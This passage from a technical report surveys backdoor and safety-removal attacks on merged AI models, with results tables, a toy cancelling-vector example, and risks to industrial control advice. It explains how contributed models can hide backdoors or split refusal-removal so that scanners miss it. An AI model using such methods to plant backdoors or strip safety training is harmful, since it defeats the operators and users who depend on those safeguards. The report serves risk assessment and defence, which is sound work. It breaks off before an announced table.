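In another of their experiments, they merged only clean models and tested the result on images containing a BadMerging trigger. The trigger still worked to some extent, because it exploits a weakness already in the base model. A BadNets trigger had no effect without a malicious contribution. Part of BadMerging's success therefore comes from the public base model rather than the contributed one, and rejecting the suspicious contribution would not remove it.

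Pawlak and colleagues tested only CLIP-style image classifiers, and they leave open whether backdoor vectors behave the same way in language models.

### From image labels to generated text

An image classifier makes one choice from a fixed list, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A small disturbance from merging can change an early token and, as a result, the rest of the answer. If each token of the attacker's text still had a 95% chance of being correct after merging, independently of the others, the chance of the whole text being correct would be about 60% for ten tokens and 8% for fifty.

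In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first backdoor attack on merging large language models. As is usual in such attacks, the attacker knows the base model but not the details of the merge. The attacker wants the merged model to produce a fixed word whenever the trigger appears, whatever the task.

The attacker looks for a backdoor direction that works across several unrelated tasks, since such a direction is more likely to work on tasks the attacker has never seen. The attacker then prunes the direction's weaker entries, amplifies the rest, and gives the contributed model a genuine skill so that people will want to merge it.

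In the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues merged three fine-tuned versions of one base model. The tasks were judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, judging whether a passage answers a question, and detecting hate speech. They repeated this for three base models of 7 to 8 billion weights and four merging algorithms. The attack succeeded 89% to 100% of the time, and always under task arithmetic. It had little effect on accuracy for clean inputs. With Llama-3-8B under task arithmetic, accuracy on sentence comparison fell from 77.8% in a clean merge to 74.4%, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by at most one point.

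The attack still had a high success rate when the malicious model's share of the merge was 0.2, well below an equal third, but it failed more often at the lowest shares. Shares above a third reduced the merged model's accuracy on the other two tasks, which might expose the attack. The success rate stayed at 100% when the number of tasks increased from two to six.

A backdoor that makes the model output a fixed, irrelevant word is weak sabotage, because anyone reading the output would notice it. Yuan and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model give a plausible but wrong label for its task, such as "equivalent" for two sentences with different meanings, and it worked about 96% of the time. This kind of backdoor is a greater concern for an advisory model, because the wrong answer looks like an ordinary one.

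### Planning for an uncertain merge

RogueMerge (2026) treats the attacker not knowing how the models will be merged as the central problem. With earlier methods, attackers put a backdoor into the contributed model and strengthen it, hoping it survives the merge. Zhang and colleagues instead optimise the attack's performance after merging, over a range of possible coefficients and against the most damaging interference, up to a chosen limit, that the other models might cause. Control engineers similarly design a controller for the worst load it is likely to meet instead of the average one. The resulting malicious task vector keeps working when the surrounding weights shift, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the merge will be done. The method also accounts for variation in the attack prompts, since the merged model will receive prompts the attacker never tried.

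The experiments cover six merging algorithms, including task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and more than 170 merged models. Most of these models combine four versions of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned respectively for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. The experiments test four types of attack. A backdoor makes the model output a fixed web address when the trigger appears. Prompt injection makes it more likely to follow instructions hidden in its input. Jailbreaking makes it answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and system prompt extraction makes it reveal its operator's confidential instructions.

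The table gives success rates averaged over four of the algorithms. The first figure in each cell is for prompts similar to those the attacker prepared for, and the second is for prompts from other sources or tasks.

| Attack | Clean merge | Best comparison attack | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 23% / 52% | 100% / 99% |
| Prompt injection | 30% / 35% | 43% / 44% | 48% / 47% |
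| Jailbreaking | 2% / 27% | 19% / 54% | 77% / 68% |
| System prompt extraction | 8% / 8% | 40% / 39% | 78% / 79% |

The backdoor result is the clearest because no clean merge produced the attacker's web address, so the whole effect comes from the malicious contribution. The address also appeared in answers to mathematics, language and medical questions when the attacker had supplied only the instruction-following model, which makes this the text equivalent of an off-task attack. The other two algorithms gave similar results. The prompt injection result is less clear because about a third of injected instructions succeeded even in clean merges. RogueMerge added 13 to 19 percentage points to that, and the best comparison attack added nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the model's limited ability to carry out the injected tasks correctly.

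The backdoor rate also depends on the base model. It was 73% for familiar prompts and 89% for the others on Qwen-2.5-7B, 79% overall on the newer Qwen3, and 100% on Granite 3.3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues varied the conditions of the merge to find out how much they matter:

- **Coefficient size.** The attacks remained effective for coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4, with slightly lower success at the bottom of that range. Larger coefficients for the honest models also weakened the backdoor, which fell from 99% to 86% when those coefficients were between 0.4 and 0.5.
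- **Number of merged tasks.** Jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 64% as the merge grew to five tasks.
- **Mismatched base checkpoints.** The honest models came from a version of Llama-3 with further training on astronomy, while the malicious one came from the original. Backdoor success fell from 99% to 84%, and jailbreaking success hardly changed.

The coefficient test leaves a gap at small values. Zhang and colleagues argue that people rarely use a value as small as 0.1, because the contributed skill would be too weak to be useful. But simple averaging and federated averaging over ten sites both give each site's model exactly that coefficient. The result for ten image classifiers in *Backdoor Vectors* suggests that a backdoor can survive at 0.1, but it does not show that the backdoor in the coefficient test would.

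The checkpoint test suggests that accidental incompatibility is an unreliable defense. Computing a model's changes against the wrong base can destroy its abilities, as the WizardCoder example showed, but the mismatch in the RogueMerge test was milder and most of the attack survived. A plant that quietly adapts a public base model to its own documents before merging would make an attacker's job harder, but probably not by much.

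Including the malicious model could even raise the merged model's score on ordinary performance tests. In the backdoor experiment under task arithmetic, the merged model averaged 132% of the base model's performance on its normal tasks, while the clean merge averaged 123%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing the malicious model for interference also made its useful skills easier to merge. Someone who tries many public models and keeps whichever improves the score, as Ilharco and colleagues did, might well choose the malicious one. Most of the detection and repair methods that Zhang and colleagues tested gave little protection.

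### Why the Merge Hijacking results conflict

The RogueMerge experiments include an adapted version of Merge Hijacking for comparison. Its backdoor worked every time in the contributed model but 0% of the time after merging, under all four merging algorithms in the main comparison. The original Merge Hijacking paper reports success rates of 89% to 100% in its main tests. Both sets of results come from language models of about the same size, fine-tuned with LoRA.

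The gap may come from the choice of target. Scoring explains little of it, since both papers count an attack as successful when the model outputs a fixed target. Yuan and colleagues mostly used a single word, in tasks where the correct answer is also only a word or two. Zhang and colleagues used a web address, which takes more tokens, and required an exact match within longer generated text, so one wrong character counts as failure. Yuan and colleagues also found that success declined as the target grew longer, which fits this explanation.

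It cannot be the whole explanation, because Yuan and colleagues also report 97.4% success on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 93.0% on programming problems, and both tasks require longer answers. In RogueMerge's tests, the adapted attack scored 0% on GSM8K.

Differences in the set-up probably account for much of the rest. For the mathematics and programming tests, Yuan and colleagues merged only two models and had trained the malicious one on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues merged four, and the malicious model's advertised skill was following instructions. They also derived the backdoor from one auxiliary task, while the original paper used four. In the original paper, using one task instead of four lowered the success rate from 100% to about 87%, so this change alone would not reduce it to zero.

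Yuan and colleagues also trained their models less, fine-tuning each one in their main tests on 500 examples, compared with 20,000 for Zhang and colleagues. Longer training usually moves the weights further, so the benign models may have interfered more with the attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Consistent with this, the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack dropped to between 77% and 81% when they merged their malicious model with publicly released mathematics models.

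Papers that introduce a new attack often report poor results for the existing attacks they compare it with. Yuan and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for BadMerging on language models, but they had left out its special trigger, and their version did not work even before merging. In their tests, LoBAM's success rate on Llama-3-8B ranged from under 1% to 100%, depending on how strongly they amplified the backdoor. At the higher setting, the contributed model could no longer do its advertised task, so a user who tested it would have rejected it. Because results depend so much on the settings, a 0% score for an existing attack is weak evidence that the attack is harmless.

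A plant operator would have to judge which experiment its merge resembles. An advisory model that returns an alarm priority, a yes or no, or a single setpoint gives short answers, like those in the tasks where Merge Hijacking did well. A model that writes pages of control logic is closer to the conditions in which the adapted version failed and RogueMerge succeeded. Neither paper tested an advisory model of this kind or a model that writes control logic.

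## How can models that pass their tests separately become unsafe once merged?

If an attacker plants a complete backdoor in one contributed model, a good enough test of that model could find it before the merge. Other attacks are harder to catch this way because each contributed model behaves properly by itself, and the dangerous behaviour appears only after someone combines the weights. Merging can also accidentally reduce the safety of models that nobody has tampered with, and the team that built the merged model may struggle to tell whether an attack or an accident caused the problem.

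### Changes that cancel

Suppose a task vector has only two entries. The first is harmless. The second pushes the model towards unsafe behaviour, but the push has an effect only when it is larger than the first entry, ignoring signs. An attacker supplies two models with the task vectors (5, 1) and (−5, 1). In both of them the 5 masks the 1, so both pass their safety tests. Their average is:

½ × (5, 1) + ½ × (−5, 1) = (0, 1)

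Merging cancels the large entries because they have opposite signs in the two models. The small entries are the same in both, so the harmful change they make remains at full size, and the large entries no longer mask it. Merging dilutes a backdoor that is in only one model, but here both models contain the same harmful change.

The toy model also shows when such an attack should fail. If someone averages the first model with a benign one whose entries are both zero, the result is (2.5, 0.5) and the mask holds. The mask also holds if the attacker's two models are merged with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives (4, 1). If both coefficients are 0.2, the result is (0, 0.4). The mask is gone, but a push of 0.4 might be too small to change what a real network does.

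### A backdoor that needs two models

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MergeBackdoor, a backdoor that appears only after merging. The attacker prepares the models together so that the trigger has no effect on any of them alone but activates the backdoor in the merged model. In earlier attacks, one of the models was already harmful before the merge.

The experiments covered image classifiers called vision transformers, an older kind of text model called BERT, and two language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. The 12 datasets included handwritten digits, traffic signs, film reviews and news articles. The attack succeeded no more often than random guessing before merging, but nearly 100% of the time afterwards. On clean inputs, the attacker's models were about as accurate as normally trained ones both before and after merging, so an ordinary acceptance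 test would show nothing wrong.

The result held for simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The backdoor also kept working across the merge settings that preserved the model's normal performance, so a team could not count on an unusual coefficient to remove it without also harming that performance.

MergeBackdoor does not require the attacker to control every model in the merge, although *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* criticises it for assuming this. Wang and colleagues also added clean models to the merge, and the backdoor still worked. The same happens in the toy model, where averaging the attacker's two models with one honest model leaves (0, 0.67). But the attacker does have to get two matching models into the same merge.

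### Losing the ability to refuse

Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training or safety alignment. TrojanMerge, the attack that Li and colleagues describe, removes these refusals. It needs no trigger, so any user's harmful request may get an answer once the merged model is running.

The attacker starts with a weight change that would make a model stop refusing harmful requests. They split this change between two contributed models and mask each part, so that a harmful request still produces roughly the usual internal response in each model. Averaging the models cancels much of the masking and reassembles the original change, as in the toy model.

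Li and colleagues ran the attack on three families of language model. In each family they modified a chat model and an instruction-following model, both fine-tuned from the same base model, then merged the two. They measured harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests. In each cell below, the first figure is for the original models and the second is for the attacker's versions.

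| Share of harmful responses | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Instruction model alone | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| The two merged | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |

The last row shows a large effect that no modified model comes close to alone. The claim that the separate models look harmless is only partly true, however. Li and colleagues describe the differences as minimal, citing a Mistral model whose rate rose from 21.9% to 26.2%. But in the Llama families, the rate rose from below 10% to over 23% in three of the four modified models. A buyer who put a few hundred harmful requests to the modified Llama 3 chat model would see it answer almost a quarter of them, while the original answers one in a hundred.

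The modified models also lost general ability, scoring 5.3 to 16.0 points lower than the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The Mistral chat model lost the most, falling from 64.1% to 48.1%. An attacker who published it as a new model would not supply the original, but a buyer could compare it with other models from the same family. The buyer would still not know the cause, because unmodified Mistral models answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests and mediocre exam scores are common among amateur fine-tuned models.

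### How the merge settings affect TrojanMerge

Where Li and colleagues do not specify the merge settings, they searched for the ones that produced the most harmful responses. Their main reported rates are therefore close to the highest an attacker could hope for, whereas someone merging models would normally choose settings for usefulness.

The overall strength of the merge matters most. Li and colleagues set each model's share of the merge, then multiply the combined change by a scaling factor. At a factor of 0.4 or less, the attack had little effect, with a harmful response rate of 20.0% for Llama 3. Safety fell sharply at about 0.6, and the attack was strongest at 1.0. If the two models have equal shares, a factor of 0.6 gives each a merging coefficient of 0.3. This is the usual default for task arithmetic, so the default is strong enough for the attack to start working.

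Unequal shares weakened the attack, as the toy model predicts, but only a large imbalance weakened it much. For Mistral, the rate was still 84.8% with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and fell to 46.9% with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, roughly twice the rate for a clean merge.

DARE deletes random entries from each task vector. Deleting 80% of them reduced the rate to 14.2% for Llama 3, but the rate for Mistral stayed above 63% at every setting. Random deletion might interfere with the cancelling because it can remove an entry from one model but leave its opposite in the other.

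The attack succeeded 66.0% to 88.1% of the time under TIES, although the toy model suggests it should fail. When two entries have opposite signs, TIES keeps one and discards the other, which would leave the mask in place in the toy model. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that TIES selects the sign of each weight separately, while the masking in a real network is a pattern spread across many weights. The toy model explains why the attack is possible but is a poor guide to which merging method would stop it.

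### Adapters that work together

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) found that this kind of attack can cause a much smaller loss of ability in the separate models than TrojanMerge did. Ding, who works at a Mercedes-Benz research centre, made pairs of LoRA adapters, one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for mathematics. Each adapter had less than 0.5% as many weights as the model it modified.

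Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models answered none of the harmful AdvBench requests with either adapter alone. With both adapters, they answered 98% to 100% according to one automatic judge and 80% to 91% according to a stricter one. MMLU scores stayed within about 1.3 points of the original model's. Ding checked the adapters' advertised skills only on Llama 3, where each adapter improved the model at the skill advertised for it.

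AdvBench also supplied the attack's training requests, so a second collection, HarmBench, is a better test of whether the effect generalises. The effect on HarmBench was smaller than on AdvBench but still large. With both adapters loaded, the models gave harmful answers to 48% to 69% of requests by the stricter judge's count, compared with 3% to 12% for the original models.

Ding then replaced one of the two colluding adapters with an honest one for programming. On Llama 3, the harmful response rate on HarmBench was 60.5% with the full pair, but 16.4% with only one colluding adapter and 4.3% with only the other. The harm therefore depended on combining the two, as in the toy model. Splitting the attack among three or four adapters gave the attacker little further benefit, and it makes it less likely that anyone will combine them all.

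These merges applied both adapters at full strength (a coefficient of 1 each). Ding infers from the shape of the loss around that point that small changes to the coefficients would not stop the attack, but this inference does not cover a change as large as lowering them to 0.3. Engineers who load two adapters side by side often use full strength, but those who merge task vectors usually do not.

Ding points out that an attacker can present two adapters as a matching set and recommend using them together, which may make it easier to get both into one merge. An industrial integrator might reasonably offer one adapter for alarm messages and another for controller tuning, and a plant that trusted the integrator would have little reason to take only one. This example is an inference, since Ding tested no industrial adapters.

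### A single model close to the edge

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describes an attack called SMOKE, which needs only one malicious model. Before merging, the attacker's model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After it is merged with benign models, the trigger makes the merged model answer those requests.

The possible settings of a model's weights include a safe region, where the model refuses requests containing the trigger, and an unsafe region, where it answers them. Merging moves the attacker's model by at most a distance ρ, so a model more than ρ inside the safe region stays safe after any merge. A model whose backdoor activates on merging must therefore start within ρ of the boundary. If ρ is 3, for example, a model 5 units inside the safe region stays safe, while a model 1 unit inside can become unsafe.

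The experiments used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5 models with 8 to 9 billion weights. They merged each malicious model with one or two honest models fine-tuned for tasks such as programming and multilingual text. Before merging, the malicious models answered none of the 120 test requests, even with the trigger. After merging with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, the merged models answered 86% to 96% of the requests that contained the trigger.

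Even without the trigger, the Llama merges answered 8% to 18% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for clean merges, so a careful tester might notice a problem without knowing the trigger. The Qwen merges answered none, so the same test would not reveal a problem. The attacker in this scenario advertises the malicious model as a safety specialist, so a cautious team might add it to a merge to make the result safer.

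### Accidental damage

Models that nobody has tampered with can also combine badly. Interference between task vectors usually makes a merged model less capable, and the losses can build up in ways that testing one change at a time does not reveal. When Lawson and Qureshi merged complete robot controllers, the merged controllers almost stopped working. Averaging a single layer often did little harm, although some layers were more sensitive than others, but the loss grew as they averaged more layers at once.

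Merging did less damage when the controllers started from the same model, and less still when that model was larger. A harder version of the experiment merged most of the layers of three controllers and then retrained the remaining layers for each robot. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, controllers that started from different random weights averaged 55.6. Controllers that started from the same small language model, and stayed close to it in training, averaged 69.8. A larger shared starting model raised the average to 92.4.

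Mismatched checkpoints are another cause. Suppose a developer updates a base model, moving one weight from 1.0 to 1.3, and a contributor fine-tunes the updated version until the weight is 1.4. The contributor's change is 0.1. If a team subtracts the old base by mistake, it gets 0.4, and adding that in full to the new base gives 1.7, which counts the developer's update twice. The opposite mistake is easy to make with an adapter, which stores only the change. Adding 0.1 to the old base gives 1.1, which leaves out the update that the adapter was trained to work with. As the WizardCoder example showed, errors like these can destroy a model's abilities. A complete failure is easy to notice, but a partly damaged model might still answer fluently while being wrong more often.

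### Accidental loss of safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights, so merging with a small coefficient can dilute it, as it can dilute a backdoor, until the model no longer refuses harmful requests. This dilution happens only if the base model lacks the safety training. If every contributor starts from a version that already has it, the merged model keeps it in full unless the contributors' own changes work against it.

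*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this kind of dilution by mixing instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models with their base models in varying proportions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, worsened as the base model's share grew, then levelled off at about the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that the base model is a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, so merging with it creates no new danger for the public. That is reasonable as an argument about public risk, but a plant that chose the instruction-tuned model for its safer behaviour is still worse off if the merged model behaves more like the base model.

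The same arithmetic can also make a model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) deals with models that lose some of their safety when fine-tuned for a new task. Merging the fine-tuned model with its pre-fine-tuning version reduced this loss and improved performance on the task. Whether a merge makes a model safer or less safe depends largely on which model the merge moves it towards. Song and Zheng note the extreme case, in which someone subtracts the safety training's task vector and recovers a model without that training.

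In *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular methods for merging specialist models and found that they passed on unsafe behaviour along with specialist skills. They proposed including safety examples when choosing how to merge. Li and colleagues cite this work to support a stronger claim, that a merged model may answer harmful requests that both of the original models would refuse.

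Their own clean merges give that claim little support. The merge of two unmodified Llama 2 models was safer than either parent, the Mistral merge fell between its parents, and the Llama 3 merge was only 1.2 percentage points worse than its less safe parent. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) also gives the claim little support. Across all ten pairings of five specialised models, the merged models answered almost none of the harmful AdvBench requests when nobody tried to trick them. These results are compatible with those of Hammoud and colleagues if the main danger is a parent that is already unsafe. An ordinary merge seems to preserve refusal fairly well when every parent refuses.

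AdvBench requests are blunt, though, and a merge may weaken alignment in subtler ways. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures in simple merges. Many were answers that a toxicity filter would let through but that had drifted from those of a carefully aligned model. The problem remains open for specialised fields. Song and Zheng discuss medicine, where a merged model has to stay factually accurate and express suitable uncertainty as well as be polite. An advisory model in a plant needs those qualities too, and a test of whether it refuses to help with crimes would not measure them.

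### Telling sabotage from accident

A team that finds a fault in a merged model can remove or replace one contribution at a time. If one contributor's model is unsafe on its own, the fault should also appear in other merges that include it. If two contributors colluded, the fault should disappear when the team removes or replaces either of their models, as it did when Ding brought in the programming adapter. But models from two honest contributors can also produce a fault only when merged together, so this test narrows down the cause without proving intent.

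The size of the change is a better clue. Dilution should pull the model towards its base and then level off, as it did on ToxiGen. It does not easily explain a merged model that is far less safe than its base and every contributed model. The comparison needs a baseline because benign fine-tuning also shifts safety scores. Ding's programming adapter raised Llama 3's harmful response rate on HarmBench from 5.6% to 16.0% without a merge or an attacker.

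A fault that appears only with one odd phrase or pattern would be strong evidence of a backdoor, since accidental damage would not be expected to depend on a trigger. However, the trigger is hard to find. Intact performance on other tasks is weaker evidence. MergeBackdoor and Ding's adapters left ordinary scores almost unchanged, whereas a badly mismatched checkpoint would lower them. But accidental dilution can also remove refusals without affecting other skills.

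An attack might also be detectable in the weights. Benign task vectors for different tasks usually point in almost unrelated directions, while the toy attack's vectors, (5, 1) and (−5, 1), are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. Two contributions that largely cancel each other would therefore be worth investigating. This idea comes only from the toy model, and in a real network the cancelling parts may be too small a share of the total change to stand out.

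According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model close enough to the safety boundary for a merge to push it over. If so, a sudden collapse in safety after merging would suggest sabotage. However, the theorem behind this claim shows only where such a model must lie, not how many models fine-tuned without malicious intent also lie there. Whether the collapse was deliberate matters for deciding whether to trust the supplier again, but not for deciding whether the merged model is fit to use.

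### Why testing the parts cannot certify the whole

A test of a contributed model measures behaviour only with that model's weights. The merged model has different weights, which nobody has tested, and a network's behaviour can change sharply between the two. Two sets of weights can both be safe while the set halfway between them is unsafe. Even perfect tests of the contributed models would therefore not establish that the merged model is safe.

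Scanners aimed at the contributed models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that even the detectors given the most information about the attack found nothing wrong with MergeBackdoor's models before merging. PEFTGuard, which scans adapters for backdoors, classified both of Ding's colluding adapters as benign, although it had not been trained on attacks of this kind.

The SMOKE experiments used a detector called BEAT to separate harmful requests with the trigger from those without it. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the malicious models before merging and 94% to 100% on the merged ones. But BEAT checks inputs as they arrive, so it can expose the backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

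A public model hub cannot test every combination in advance. Ding gives the example of a repository with 10,000 adapters. Testing them individually takes 10,000 tests, but they form almost 50 million pairs, which one machine would need 95 years to test at a minute per pair. There are about 167 billion groups of three, and every group can be merged with many different coefficients.

A plant's task is much smaller because it needs to test only the merged model it intends to run, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend checking that model. The result applies only to that exact set of weights, so the plant needs to test again if it changes a coefficient, uses another adapter or updates the base model. In a federated system, every round of averaging produces a different merged model, so last month's safety test doesn't cover the model in use.

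## How does a corrupted model produce an unsafe control recommendation?

As of October 2026, there is no sign that anyone has publicly demonstrated a merge attack on an industrial control model. Research on backdoors in merged models covers image classifiers, general language models and, in *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), diffusion models, which generate images. The argument that a merge attack could endanger a plant therefore joins findings from separate experiments:

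- Backdoors can survive merging in general-purpose models.
- Backdoors can make a model that nobody has merged write malicious control code or send a robot the wrong command.
- Language models that nobody has attacked make mistakes that upset simulated plants.

Nobody has tested the whole chain, from a malicious contributed model to a disturbed physical process.

A corrupted merged model can fail through general degradation or through a backdoor. Interference or a mismatched base model can cause general degradation, which spreads errors over many inputs and so lowers the model's average test score. A backdoor concentrates its errors on the few inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose an advisory model makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and 20 of them are bad for ordinary reasons. If a backdoor activates once, the total rises to 21, and nothing marks the extra one as deliberate. The ordinary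 error rate of these models therefore matters to security, because ordinary errors make a deliberate one harder to notice.

### A wrong setpoint

Consider a vessel that runs at 80 °C, with an alarm at 90 °C and a trip at 95 °C that shuts the process down. An advisory model recommends a setpoint of 93 °C, and the operator enters it. Assume the temperature has a first-order response, which means that it rises quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears the new setpoint. After t minutes it is:

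T(t) = 80 + 13 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

The 13 is the size of the change in degrees. The 20 is the time constant in minutes, the time the temperature takes to cover about 63% of the change. The vessel reaches 85.1 °C after 10 minutes and 88.2 °C after 20. The alarm sounds when the temperature has risen by 10 of the 13 degrees:

t = 20 × ln(13/3) ≈ 29 minutes

For almost half an hour, the operator sees the temperature following its setpoint normally. The only warning on the screen is that the setpoint is above the alarm limit. If nobody responds to the alarm, the temperature levels off at 93 °C and the trip never acts. The vessel then runs 2 degrees below the trip point instead of 15, so a small disturbance could shut it down.

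A smaller error is harder to notice. If the model recommends 88 °C, the vessel settles below the alarm limit and no alarm sounds. But suppose a cooling fault occurs later that the controller cannot correct, and that it would eventually raise the temperature by 20 degrees with the same time constant. The operator then has much less time to respond:

| Time after the fault begins | Vessel at 80 °C | Vessel at 88 °C |
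|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 13.9 min | 2.1 min |
| Trip acts | 27.7 min | 8.6 min |
| Time between alarm and trip | 13.9 min | 6.5 min |

The wrong setpoint does no visible harm until the fault occurs, and an investigator might blame only the cooling system. There could also be less time in a real vessel than this calculation suggests, since heat-releasing reactions often speed up as they get hotter.

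General degradation would probably make the model's recommendations erratic, perhaps 77 °C one day and 84 °C the next, until the staff stopped trusting it. A model with a backdoor could recommend 88 °C only when the trigger is present and make sound recommendations the rest of the time. After months of good recommendations, the operator would have a reason to accept the bad one.

Wen (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Industrial Control System with an Improved CVSS*, scored thirty cyberattack scenarios for a stirred-tank reactor by multiplying a severity rating by a probability rating. Changing a level or temperature setpoint inside the PLC could at worst lead to a fire or an explosion, but it scored only 0.63, partly because the attacker needs high access privileges. The highest score, 3.14, went to a deceptive email attachment that may lead an operator to take the wrong action. The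 scores were calculated rather than tested, and none of the scenarios involves AI. But like the email attachment, a corrupted advisory model would work through a person, and if that person already has permission to change the setpoint, the attacker wouldn't need it.

### A missed or false diagnosis

A model that misidentifies a fault can recommend the wrong remedy even when every number in the recommendation is within its normal range. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured how often language models misdiagnose faults when they can consult a conventional diagnostic tool. The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark in control research. Seven recent language models each diagnosed 150 simulated runs, choosing from six classes, first from the process data alone and later also with a diagnosis from a specialist model,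 a simple statistical classifier.

The language models were right 64.67% of the time on their own and 77.43% of the time when given the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone was right 83.33% of the time, so giving a language model the final say made diagnoses less accurate. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 92.76% of the time.

Most of the loss came from cases where the language models did not adopt the specialist's correct diagnosis. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model's initial diagnosis was wrong, and the final answer stayed wrong in 140 of them. The opposite error was less common. In 99 cases the language model was initially right and the specialist was wrong, and the model switched to the wrong diagnosis in 15 of them.

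These figures suggest that a language model would reject some of the bad advice from a backdoored specialist, because the models tested rejected most of the specialist's bad advice when they had the right answer themselves. But those were the specialist's natural mistakes, and an attacker's might be more convincing. The figures also suggest that a sound specialist would give limited protection if the backdoor were in the language model, since even uncorrupted models failed to use its correct diagnosis in almost half the cases where they needed it.

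The operator would see a named fault and a plausible explanation. A screen that also showed the specialist's diagnosis would reveal a disagreement, but Kim's counts imply that the two disagreed in more than a third of cases even without an attack. A missed fault is harder to notice because the operator sees nothing. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) cites a successful backdoor attack of this kind on industrial anomaly detectors, the models that watch a process for unusual behaviour. That attack did not involve merging either.

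### How a wrong diagnosis can trip a plant

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), who works for the chemical company SABIC, let language models act on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The models sat above the conventional controllers and could change setpoints, switch on protective components that engineers had designed in advance, run approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. They could not move a valve directly. Software checked each proposed action against fixed limits and simulated the effects of setpoint changes before allowing them.

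The 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, made 39 episodes. In 15 episodes, the basic controllers could not prevent a trip. The last column below shows how often a model named the right cause at least once during an episode, which is a generous measure.

| What supervised the plant | Trips in 39 episodes | Right diagnosis at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | – |
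| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 74% |

These are strong results for the language models, which had no special training for the plant. In one failure, Sonnet at low effort tripped the plant during a disturbance in the feed composition. It blamed a sticking valve, switched on the wrong protective component and kept correcting setpoints while the liquid level in one vessel rose to its safety limit. At high effort, the same model identified the real cause in the same episode and kept the plant running. Every action in the failed episode had passed the software's checks, which shows that a wrong diagnosis can trip the plant through actions that each look acceptable. This is a single case, so it gives no error rate.

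GLM-5.2's two trips seem to be different. Alhazmi's significance figures fit only if both occurred in episodes that the basic controllers would have survived without help. If so, the model kept the plant running in all 15 hard episodes but tripped it twice when it should not have intervened.

However, a wrong diagnosis often did no harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest diagnostic accuracy but never tripped the plant. A simple table of rules also kept the plant within its limits, although it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 hard episodes. When a model can choose only from a short list of mostly safe actions, it can be wrong about the cause and still choose an adequate response. An attacker who wanted to cause a trip would therefore need a misdiagnosis that leads to an unsafe action, at a moment when that action would trip the plant.

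### A wrong or missing step in a procedure

Engineers may ask an assistant for the steps to start a unit, clean a tank or respond to an alarm. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), a survey of threats to industrial systems, warns that a poisoned language model might recommend the wrong procedure or misclassify a dangerous fault. It presents these as scenarios and does not test them, so this failure has the least direct evidence.

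A missing step is probably harder to notice than a wrong one. Suppose the correct procedure is to drain a vessel, vent it and then open it. An operator can question a strange step that the model adds, but if the model leaves out the venting, each remaining step is correct, and only someone who remembers the full procedure will see a problem.

Repeating the request might show whether a degraded model or a backdoor caused the omission. A degraded model would be more likely to drop different steps each time, while a backdoor would tend to drop the same step whenever the trigger was present. An operator who asked again with the same documents attached would then get the same incomplete list and might take the repetition as confirmation that the list was correct.

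### Faulty control logic

PLC programs also have to put steps in the right order. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running PLC programs written by language models in a simulated plant. After each program cycle, the simulator updated the positions of the machines and workpieces, then sent new sensor readings to the program. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each tested under several operating conditions, for a total of 473 cases.

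In one example, a gripper had to take hold of a workpiece before a lift raised it. The generated program issued the commands in the right order, but it waited for a fixed time between them instead of checking that the gripper had hold of the workpiece. If the gripper was slow, though still within its specified range, the lift went up without the workpiece.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback. An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task links several functions within a job, and a hard task has separate jobs that share equipment. A case can succeed and still break a safety rule, for example by moving a machine when an interlock should have prevented it.

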